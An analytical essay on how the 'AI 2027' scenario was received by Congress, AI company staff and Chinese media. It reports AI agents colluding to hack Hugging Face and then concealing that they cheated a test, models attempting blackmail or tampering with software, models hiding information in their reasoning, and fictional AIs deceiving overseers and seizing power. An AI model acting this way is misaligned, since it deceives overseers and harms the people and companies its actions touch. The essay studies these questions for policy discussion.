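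Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them. He concluded that America had to win, and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said it certainly could. Clark disagreed, comparing safety research to the airbags and seat belts that help sell cars.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the plot of AI 2027, in which an AI called Agent-4 plans to build its own successor when its overseers become suspicious. Moran said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how the United States could make the best use of this while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if that AI occasionally tries blackmail. Beall said the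 danger begins once an AI can build its successors, and Moran agreed that this was a critical red line.

| Member | Fear or question | Source the member gave |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | A rogue AI army; AGI released before it is safe | The Matrix, the bunker report and an Anthropic experiment |
| Dunn | AI that blackmails people or hides its intentions | Clark's newsletter |
| Tokuda | Any country losing control of superintelligence | Beall's testimony and "many experts in the field" |
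| Johnson | The country isn't acting urgently enough | The witnesses' remarks that morning |
| Moran | AI that does its own research | None |

### Who had the members' attention

Members readily named their sources in other questions that day. Ritchie Torres cited a Politico analysis of energy projects, Ro Khanna the work of an MIT economist, and Seth Moulton an article he had written himself. Nobody cited AI 2027, and fear of looking silly hardly explains this, since the hearing opened with The Matrix. Of the five members, only Moran could easily have taken his idea from the scenario without saying so, but his staff or an AI company could also have given it to him.

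The witnesses had more obvious influence. Beall (2025) told the committee that America was in two races with China, the familiar one for money and military power and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because everyone might lose. He asked for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. Tokuda and Johnson cited him by name.

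Clark told the committee that AI like "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and he repeated this to several members. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher does not appear until August 2027. Anyone who left the hearing thinking that AGI was at most two years away had heard it from Clark, whose company was trying to build it.

Johnson's reaction is also relevant to SE Gyges's argument that AI 2027 backfired with Vance by making people think about beating China. When Beall warned of catastrophe, Johnson immediately brought up the race with China, without AI 2027's story of stolen models to prompt him. The committee focuses on China, so its members would be likely to respond this way whether or not they had read AI 2027.

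People who follow AI policy saw the hearing as a turning point. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", and linked it to recent essays by Senator Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary. It did not cite AI 2027 as a cause. thezvi quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought Congress had never discussed AGI so seriously. thezvi was less impressed and thought most of the talk assumed that winning was what mattered.

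The less optimistic view fits the transcript better. The fourteen members who asked questions spent most of their time on chips, electricity, jobs and China. Transformer admitted that its optimism might be wishful thinking, because Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Moran followed up by sponsoring an AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. By the summer of 2026, according to the news site Forkast, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute had strengthened the sponsors' case. The institute had recorded ten cases of unsanctioned behaviour on the live internet in 122 test runs. In the worst of them, one of Anthropic's models tried to tamper with an open-source software project.

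### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

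*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers, including the AI Futures Project, use "AGI" for AI that merely matches people. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. On a strict reading, the bill might therefore ban a product that was already on sale.

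The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention AI 2027, and neither does the summary of the bill. In the press release, the sponsors give three reasons for the legislation. The first is that company leaders admit they do not fully understand or control their systems. The second is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. The third is that all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if it became unsafe, which in the sponsors' view they had not done.

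The most dramatic of these incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later described it to a Senate subcommittee (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test.

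The press release quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. AI systems that cooperate without their makers' knowledge are central to AI 2027, but Sanders could cite a real case instead.

The attack does not explain where his position came from, though, because Sanders had already called for a treaty to ban superintelligence two months earlier, on 11 May 2026. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he cited the American and Chinese scientists he had brought to the Capitol that spring, who had warned him that the world was "woefully unprepared". According to the transcript by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, they discussed whether the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

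Sanders had also met campaigners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that he had appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate. Ladish was part of a wider publicity campaign whose organisers sponsored social media posts and worked with online celebrities. Many people in that movement knew AI 2027 well, so Sanders may have learned of the scenario through them. But there is much stronger evidence that the scientists influenced him, because he named them himself. The July attack helps to explain the bill's timing.

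Casar gave similar reasons. In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said companies were admitting "almost every few days" that their models had escaped control. He, Ramirez and colleagues had also written to the Speaker of the House to request hearings where they could question AI executives under oath, citing the executives' own predictions of mass unemployment.

The bill also differs from the AI Futures Project's own proposal. AI 2040 recommends a slowdown that still leads to superintelligence, in 2040, whereas Sanders and Casar would never allow superintelligence. They therefore probably didn't take their policy from Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

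Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it, but that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

### Panic on Capitol Hill

On 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Moran was calmer and said "we need AI to flourish".

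The bill was already public by then, so these warnings cannot have prompted it. But they are the obvious cause of the wider rush, since members responded within days. AI 2027 had been available for seventeen months without producing anything similar. It may have made some members more willing to believe the warnings, but so may the Hugging Face attack, a real event from two months earlier.

Other members were unmoved. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That attitude would give members who had read AI 2027 a reason not to mention it. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a way for AI companies to make money.

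A member of Congress might also have mentioned the scenario outside official documents, as Vance did when he said in passing on a podcast that he had read it. The transcript and the press release show what members chose to cite when making their case. That is some evidence of what had impressed them, but it doesn't show that nobody in Congress had read the scenario.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

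Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 at a hearing called "Rogue AI", held by a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Liu described the Hugging Face attack as the hearing's central example. Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited the recent warnings about extinction, according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

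In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now led "a small research nonprofit". He did not mention AI 2027, but much of what he said came from its plot. He pointed out that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and said that a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, which is close to the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027. Humans would then, he said, resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on.

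Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also gave senators a short timeline, saying it could happen within two years.

Kokotajlo asked for much more openness from AI companies. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had only six days on the premises. He also asked for a limit on the share of computing power that goes into AI research, and suggested 10%. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half of theirs for it. A company that went from half to 10% would have a fifth as much computing power for research, and could use the freed capacity for customers and safety work. This limit is far milder than the Sanders bill, and a regulator could measure computing use more easily than alignment.

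The subcommittee's invitation to Kokotajlo is probably the best evidence that AI 2027 mattered in Congress, because the scenario made him one of the best-known people warning about automated research. But he was also a former OpenAI employee who publicly criticized the company, which would interest a senator investigating it. And the subcommittee invited him only after a real attack, almost eighteen months after he published the scenario.

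The senators mostly argued about liability and China. Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies pay for damage caused by recklessly designed agents. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also had a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Beall had asked the House for a similar testing programme in 2025.

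Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, objected that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had the same worry. Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned this, asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents run wild. By his argument, China has its own reason to want control over AI, though that doesn't show it would sign an agreement. Vance left out this reason when he spoke in Rome about a pause.

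Gallego had also proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Later in the year the Center for American Progress, a large liberal think tank, argued for a similar committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, citing the danger of automated AI research. AI 2027 had based its story about a fictional company on that danger in April 2025. By the time the think tank wrote, AI was writing almost all the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Kokotajlo had told the Senate, and both companies were working on automating the rest.

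## Staff and leaders of AI companies

AI 2027 is about a company that builds AI, so the staff of real AI companies were best placed to judge it. Its influence on them is hard to show, because their leaders had been making similar forecasts before it came out.

### The forecasts that came first

In March 2025, the month before AI 2027 was published, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and computer science. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes Anthropic as the only AI company with official AGI timelines. Anthropic's date for such systems was, if anything, earlier than AI 2027's.

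In February 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on his blog that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Six days before AI 2027 appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw such claims from company leaders as marketing spin.

AI 2027 opens with predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years, and it quotes Altman on his plans for superintelligence. The companies therefore can't have got the idea of imminent AGI from the scenario, but their staff could still have learned something from its account of how a company loses control of its own models.

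### Three reactions at Anthropic

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the warmest response of any company leader. Eleven days after AI 2027 was published, he wrote in issue 408 of *Import AI*, his newsletter about AI research, that it was "very, very good, and likely much of it will come true" (Clark, 2025). He thought it was the best treatment yet of what living through exponential progress might be like, and he assumed most of his readers already knew it because there had been so much chatter about it.

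Clark's praise for AI 2027 reflected where he thought AI was going, and he did not exaggerate what it could already do. In the same issue he reviewed a system from the Japanese company Sakana that writes research papers on its own. Sakana had entered three of the system's papers for a conference workshop, and one scored well enough to get in. Clark pointed out that this paper basically reported an idea that hadn't worked, and he judged that the system was not yet producing meaningful insights.

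Clark was worried by how little governments do in the story. They help the company build infrastructure and improve its security, and they eventually negotiate treaties. He said this made sense, but he found it "ahistorical and bizarre" for such an important technology. Kokotajlo has since said that the story shows an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would act differently.

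Clark's comment shows what a senior person at a leading company took from AI 2027. But he had worked on AI policy for years, so the story is very unlikely to have started his worries about governments. He did not say that it had changed his forecast or Anthropic's plans.

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, disliked AI 2027. Soon after it came out, she posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", and she later explained why in a podcast, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She said she had learned nothing from AI 2027 about what she could do, even though she worked on AI's effects on society. She expected the general public to find it too much like science fiction and people already in AI to find it of little use, which left a narrow audience of technology workers who were open to the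 idea but not yet convinced. A friend of hers in AI safety had found it depressing.

Huang mainly objected that the story makes the future look like something that happens to people. Events follow one another so smoothly that readers can't see where anyone might have chosen differently, until a 6–4 vote decides between extinction and a golden age. She also found it implausible that the story's AI safety researchers, who are terrified of misaligned AI, would hand their own research over to copies of an AI without enough checks. And she thought it was a sleight of hand to focus readers on one line on a graph and then tell them the margins of error were very wide.

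Kokotajlo replied to her post. By Huang's account, he said the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. They would publish a positive vision and policy proposals later, because these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also believed that no responsible, competent people were in charge, so a broad public conversation was better than asking a handful of powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have waited until the proposals were ready. Waiting would have delayed AI 2027 by fifteen months, until the release of AI 2040.

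In AI 2027, models stop reasoning in written English and begin to think in "neuralese", a dense code of numbers that people can't read. In a May 2025 interview, Patel asked two other Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, whether real models would do the same.

Douglas answered that models had so far shown a surprisingly strong bias towards text. Bricken called it an empirical question but thought some such language was "somewhat likely", because every word a model writes costs money and companies will want it to use fewer. Douglas added that there is pressure for models' writing to stay readable while they work with people, and that this pressure reverses once they work mostly with each other. Bricken also said a model could hide information in blank spaces while its written reasoning looked harmless.

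Marcus had mocked neuralese by comparing it to Star Trek's "positronic brain". Patel's two guests, who build AI models, took the idea much more seriously, which counts against that comparison. But Patel had raised the subject, and neither guest gave an opinion of the scenario as a whole.

Within two months of AI 2027's publication, Patel was also using it as a source of numbers in his interview with two Anthropic researchers. He cited its forecast that the world's supply of AI chips in 2028 would equal 100 million Nvidia H100s, ten times the supply in 2025, and asked whether that would be enough to run all the AI workers companies would want. Douglas reasoned that if a chip can produce 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, each chip does the thinking of 100 people. By that measure, 100 million chips would equal 10 billion people. Douglas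 nonetheless thought a serious shortage of computing power for running AI was highly likely in 2027 and 2028.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Members of the AI Futures Project also spoke about the scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer. Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned this in their round-up of the first few weeks, along with talks at Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists, but did not say who spoke, who had invited them or how the audience reacted.

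The talk is good evidence that some OpenAI staff knew of the scenario, and someone there was evidently willing to host the project a year after Kokotajlo had left in protest. It does not show that the scenario influenced them, because a technology company may invite an outside speaker out of curiosity, and Kokotajlo still had former colleagues there. Showing influence would require one of the staff to say what they thought or did differently afterwards.

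Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the authors in the second half of 2025, during the online debate in which SE Gyges criticised the scenario. Nanda did not fully agree with Kokotajlo, and he vouched for him as a forecaster more than for AI 2027. He recalled that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI, and that those views had predicted the future better than Nanda's own.

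Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI 2027 was "less wild" to people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind than to everyone else, because many of them expected something like it to happen. He added that not all of them did, and that there was a lot of controversy inside the companies. Reactions at Anthropic were divided in this way.

This evidence is second-hand, though, and the people who talk to Kokotajlo are not a random sample of company staff, because those who share his worries are more likely to seek him out. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff expect something like AI 2027 and that they are three times as likely as their colleagues to discuss it with him. He would then talk to 90 believers for every 70 others, so 56% of his contacts would agree with him. He could honestly report that most of the people he knew at the company expected an intelligence explosion when fewer than a third of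 the staff did. An anonymous survey of staff at the three companies would be much better evidence.

Kokotajlo also said that security staff at AI companies had told him the Chinese government had probably already penetrated their companies and could take whatever it really wanted. They saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. He said the companies could do more, such as stopping researchers from discussing their work outside their own teams, but had decided that this would put them behind their rivals. His account closely matches the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027.

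He said that part of the reason for writing AI 2027 was "to sort of wake up the world". Company leaders were saying in public that they would build superhuman AI within a few years, but this was easy to dismiss as hype. He wanted outsiders to see that many researchers believed it, and that the companies really did plan to automate AI research first to speed up their progress. Inference Magazine similarly suggested that readers could take the scenario as fiction that had grown out of the AI companies' intellectual milieu.

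So there is much better evidence that AI 2027 conveyed the companies' expectations to outsiders than that it changed anything inside the companies. But Nanda's recollection means that Kokotajlo did not simply pick up his views at OpenAI. Kokotajlo also wrote his 2021 forecast before he worked there, but he ended it before AGI, so it can't show how much his time at the company influenced the later part of AI 2027.

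### Was it marketing for the companies?

A story that spreads the companies' expectations might also help them raise money. Marcus called AI 2027 "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". He argued that the companies' claims about imminent AGI are badly flawed, and that a vivid story by outsiders distracts people from the flaws. When the authors pushed back their dates, Marcus repeated the criticism and added that Altman had probably loved every minute of it.

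If he is right, there should be some trace of it:

| What the charge would lead one to expect | What is known |
|---|---|
| Company leaders recommend the scenario | Clark did, while calling the near-absence of governments in it deeply worrying |
| Companies use it when they ask for money | Marcus cites no pitch or investor document |
| Investors say that it persuaded them | Marcus names none |
| Altman welcomed it | Marcus is guessing |

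The lack of documents is weak evidence against the charge, since companies rarely publish what they show investors. The timing is stronger evidence against it, because before AI 2027 was published, Altman and Amodei were already telling a larger audience than Kokotajlo's that AGI was close, and researchers were already calling their claims spin. AI 2027 could have made the companies' existing sales pitch more credible, because Kokotajlo had publicly fallen out with OpenAI.

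Better evidence would resemble what followed Citrini's scenario about mass unemployment, when the shares of many companies in it fell the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in April 2025, when AI 2027 was published, so nobody could have seen such a quick effect on them. An investor's memo or a fund manager's recollection could still reveal a slower one.

Gyges thought AI 2027 could work as an advertisement even though OpenBrain's best model lies to the company and, in the race ending, its successor helps to kill nearly everyone. He believed that any description of a technology as dangerous also makes it sound valuable, since an AI that could take over the world could also do any job an investor might want done.

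Gyges did not think that anyone had paid the authors or that Kokotajlo was deliberately promoting OpenAI. He thought Kokotajlo had spent years surrounded by information that OpenAI had an interest in spreading, and had come to see AI research as a race that OpenAI was trying to win. He noticed that AI 2027 tends to settle uncertain questions the way OpenAI would prefer. For example, it assumes that benchmarks are a good guide to real ability and that whoever has the most computing power wins. In the slowdown ending, the President even gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. Gyges estimated that most of the shaky assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if true.

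Nanda called this kind of explanation ridiculous. He said that most of the main authors had never worked at an AI company, and that Kokotajlo had been willing to lose millions of dollars to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, so he may gain if OpenAI does well, but Gyges himself thought this mattered little compared with the rest of Kokotajlo's record.

Another participant in the debate said both sides were mixing up where the ideas came from with what they do once they are public. The same predictions would have been just as useful to OpenAI if someone had made them in complete isolation from the company, and even an honest author can help a company sell shares. Nanda's defence is about the origin of the ideas, while Marcus's charge is mostly about their effect.

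Kokotajlo's replies have the same limitation, since they answer an accusation of bad faith that Marcus did not make. Marcus mostly praised the authors' intentions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the leaders' statements might include a lot of marketing hype, but that many researchers inside and outside the companies believed them. AI 2027 also says in a footnote that its authors were "emphatically" not trying to bring about what they predicted.

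Huang described how the effect might work without bad faith. Investors fund something because it is hyped, the money makes it win the market, and so the prediction comes true. This could happen with AI 2027. But the argument applies to hype in general, and most of the hype about AGI came from companies with far more money and publicity than the AI Futures Project.

### Automated research and a resignation in 2026

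In 2026 some company announcements began to resemble AI 2027. In May, Clark predicted a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In AI 2027, which Clark had praised, Agent-4 is working on its successor about a year earlier, by the autumn of 2027. Anthropic's new research institute also reported signs that AI was already speeding up AI research.

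The following month Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published a post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that each engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also urged the whole industry to pause.

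Eight times as much code does not mean that research goes eight times as fast. In AI 2027, too, Agent-3 automates coding but speeds up research much less. Still, about a year after AI 2027 came out, the increase in code is in the direction it predicted.

This makes AI 2027 look better as a forecast, but it is not evidence of influence. Anthropic based its warning on measurements of its own engineers' work, and Clark told Axios he was looking at a technological trend. The company already expected very powerful AI by early 2027 before the scenario existed. Anyone at Anthropic who watched Claude take over the coding could have reached the same conclusion without reading the scenario.

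Critics again suspected marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic had suggested nuclear arms-control agreements as a loose model for a pause, and said that the other leading companies would have to join and show that they had slowed. It did not answer the magazine's questions about how this would work or about the criticism that it exaggerated what its systems could do. Whatever its motives, Anthropic could attract worldwide attention to self-improving AI with its own figures, and had little need for fictional scenarios such as AI 2027.

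A warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, alarmed Congress in September 2026. He had given up his shares in the company when he resigned, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this protected him from the charge that he stood to profit. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", or would use the moment to demand different conditions.

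OpenBrain's researchers face much the same choice over Agent-4. But people in AI safety had been discussing that choice for years, and Coxon had worked at a company where it was becoming a practical one. The resemblance between his warning and the plot doesn't show that AI 2027 helped him decide, though a statement from him saying so would. If Coxon was following Kokotajlo's example, the closer parallel is Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI a year before AI 2027, when Kokotajlo also put his equity at risk.

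## Readers in China and other countries

AI 2027 mostly casts China as the villain. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, but China's leading company still trails OpenBrain, and in the slowdown ending the AIs arrange a coup against the Chinese government. People in China could nevertheless open the website without using a VPN to get around the country's internet blocks, and Chinese writers were summarising the scenario within a day.

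### The first few days

In *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, jeanne_ and eeeee studied this first wave. The two searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, partly with an AI research tool, and posted their results on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2025. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April and described nine items:

| Item | Known audience | The race with China |
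|---|---|---|
| AI Era's article, on Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Left out |
| Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Debated at length |
| Walkthrough on Bilibili, a video site | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Part of Patel's interview, on Bilibili | 844 views | The excerpt stops before it |
| Post on Weibo, a microblogging site | Unknown | Mentioned briefly |
| Liu Wei's blog | Unknown | Covered in detail |
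| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Covered |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | One like, one comment | Left out, apart from a joke |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | Unknown | Left out |

Some of the writers treated AI 2027 as a serious forecast, and others called it scaremongering or science fiction. jeanne_ and eeeee concluded that few people were paying attention, but that conclusion fits only the small posts. They could not find out how many people had read the article on the two news sites, and the Zhihu thread had a large audience.

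On Zhihu, many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by the commenter's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI. Others suspected that AI 2027 was meant to influence American policy. One commenter took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record, and another questioned how hard alignment was and criticised the story's treatment of chip controls.

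A few commenters wanted China to "reunite with Taiwan" or be tougher on the United States. Gary Marcus had warned that the plot would encourage hawks in both countries, and these comments are consistent with his warning. SE Gyges feared that Americans would read the scenario as a lesson about beating China, and some Chinese readers evidently read it that way too. But these anonymous commenters don't make policy, and they may have been hawks before they read it.

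### The article on Sina Finance and The Paper

The most prominent article came from AI Era, a technology publication with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat. It appeared on WeChat on 4 April, then on the financial site Sina Finance and on The Paper, a state media outlet. According to its headline, the doomsday timeline had arrived, superintelligence would take over the world in 2027, and humans would become NPCs, the background characters in video games.

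AI Era reduced the story to eight dated entries. The first, for late 2025, covers the world's most expensive AI. Later entries cover automated programming, lost jobs and self-improving AI, and by the last, for December 2027, Agent-5 is consolidating power and humans have a few months left to control their future. AI Era left out AI 2027's entries for mid-2026, when China wakes up to AGI, and February 2027, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2. It also dated Agent-2's creation to March 2027, a month after the theft in the original.

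Leaving out China makes the story harder to understand. A reader who doesn't know that DeepCent is close behind sees a company lose control of its AI but doesn't learn why stopping was so difficult. The timeline also leaves out the slowdown ending, which makes the disaster look inevitable.

AI Era ended its article with criticism of the forecast from Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose. It also warned that some of the team's views were extreme, such as Kokotajlo's estimate the year before of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity. It left out China's part in the scenario.

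### Did the writers censor themselves?

jeanne_ and eeeee thought that the writers had probably censored themselves, leaving out anything that might cost them their accounts. The authorities had not blocked the website, although it describes a coup against the Communist Party, and Chinese censors mostly go after material that could mobilise crowds. A cautious writer would not need an order to leave out the coup.

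Several details fit this explanation. The presenter of the Bilibili walkthrough skipped the protests against the Chinese government. Liu Wei wrote about the theft and about Chinese AI betraying its makers, but thinly disguised China as "East Big". The Juejin author labelled the scenario science fiction and then discussed stolen models and Taiwan quite freely. Liu Pangpang printed the entry about China waking up and joked that it had done so ahead of schedule, which suggests there was no general ban on the subject.

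The evidence is still indirect. jeanne_ and eeeee compared texts but did not report asking any writer or editor about the cuts, and they said that editors, publishers or officials might have been responsible. The writers also seem to have copied one another. AI Era gave the report's length as 76 pages, though it has 71, and Yumiok's author repeated the mistake and also left out China. If that author was summarising AI Era's summary, a single decision to omit China produced two of the nine items.

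Some cuts can be explained without censorship. The video of Patel's interview contains the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation. It leaves out the discussion of China, but also a harmless one about whether superintelligence could transform science, so the uploader may have just taken the beginning. AI Era was condensing a long story and also dropped the stumbling agents of mid-2025. Headline writers in other countries, who had no reason to fear censors, left out China too.

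AI Era, however, left China out of a whole timeline, not just a headline, which is harder to explain by lack of space. The Paper's editors probably weren't the ones who removed the entries about China, because AI Era's own post already lacked them. Self-censorship is the most likely explanation in this case, though AI Era's staff may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

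jeanne_ and eeeee hoped that censorship might one day reveal how seriously the Chinese government takes AGI. If leaders came to see it as a matter of national security, they might block foreign forecasts, restrict discussion at home and issue an official line. It is harder to learn anything from the absence of censorship. It could mean that the government isn't worried about AGI, or only that too few people were reading AI 2027 to worry a censor.

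### A larger study

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed a bigger sample of mainland Chinese sources, 61 in all, on four Western essays. More than 20 of them were about AI 2027, and he estimated their total readership at over a million.

Twenty articles would need to average 50,000 views to reach a million. This is plausible, since most of the sources in his sample had between 1,000 and 100,000 views and Zhihu threads about AI 2027 had nearly 200,000. But anyone who read three summaries is counted three times, and most readers saw a summary, not the scenario itself. Few Chinese people seem to have listened to the English-language podcasts either. On one Chinese podcast app, Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* had 39 plays and no comments.

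Duff found that 60% of the sources on AI 2027 mentioned competition between the United States and China. In the earlier study, five of nine items (56%) did. The samples probably overlap, so the similar figures are only modest confirmation. Duff also thought that individual writers and editors were the most likely source of the omissions.

His best evidence for this comes from another of the essays, "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, but only 18% of the sources on his essay mentioned competition with China. One translator replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The financial site Wall Street News published nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph about the party. Chinese writers seem to have cut more when the criticism was more direct, as one would expect if they were being careful. But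 China is also easier to leave out of a summary of Amodei's essay, because the plot of AI 2027 depends on the race with China.

Chinese writers discussed the end of the world much more openly. This is a little surprising, because the government strongly promotes AI and the public is optimistic about it. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* reported that officials may be silencing pessimists, and that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes. In survey figures quoted in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought that AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Yet a state news site ran an AI Era article with doomsday in its headline. This may be because the article's doomsday involved an American company in the future, whereas crashes on Chinese roads embarrass Chinese companies and regulators now.

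Duff described most of the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and 85% of his sources took no position on the essay they discussed. This shows that Chinese writers reported the ideas fairly, but not that they or their readers agreed.

### Officials and researchers

Neither study records a response to AI 2027 from a Chinese official. The only state media coverage of it that Duff found was in The Paper, though a state-backed think tank discussed one of the other essays. The closest thing to a researcher's response is the Weibo post, which came from an account affiliated with Peking University. Its author treated the scenario as a serious projection and asked for a deeper public conversation about what kind of future people want. But both studies were about online media, so they could easily have missed a remark in an official's speech or a scientist's seminar.

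Duff thought such essays could still influence policy. Research by Matt Sheehan suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and bring the ideas into the regulatory process. Readers at Chinese AI companies might also learn that AGI could be hard to control. Such influence is plausible, but Duff named no regulation or company decision that AI 2027 had affected.

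### Chinese coverage in 2026

Some later Chinese coverage treated AI 2027 as a prophecy. In August 2026 NetEase ran an article by the investment news service ChinaVenture titled *AI最恐怖的预言，一步步成真了* ("AI's most terrifying prophecy is coming true, step by step"). The writer went into unusual detail, explaining how the supplements measure computing power and citing the website's panel of forecasts, which put AI at a professional level in biotechnology by late 2026. The writer also pointed out that anyone who knew the industry could have predicted some of what AI 2027 got right, such as the boom in data centres.

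The article on NetEase discussed China but portrayed it more flatteringly than AI 2027 does. According to the writer, AI 2027 had predicted that in mid-2026 China would have an "AI awakening", find a good solution to its shortage of computing power, build a first-rate model and become involved in a dispute over distillation. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a common technique and much less embarrassing than the theft China commits in AI 2027. The writer also said, wrongly, that Kokotajlo had given up his OpenAI shares.

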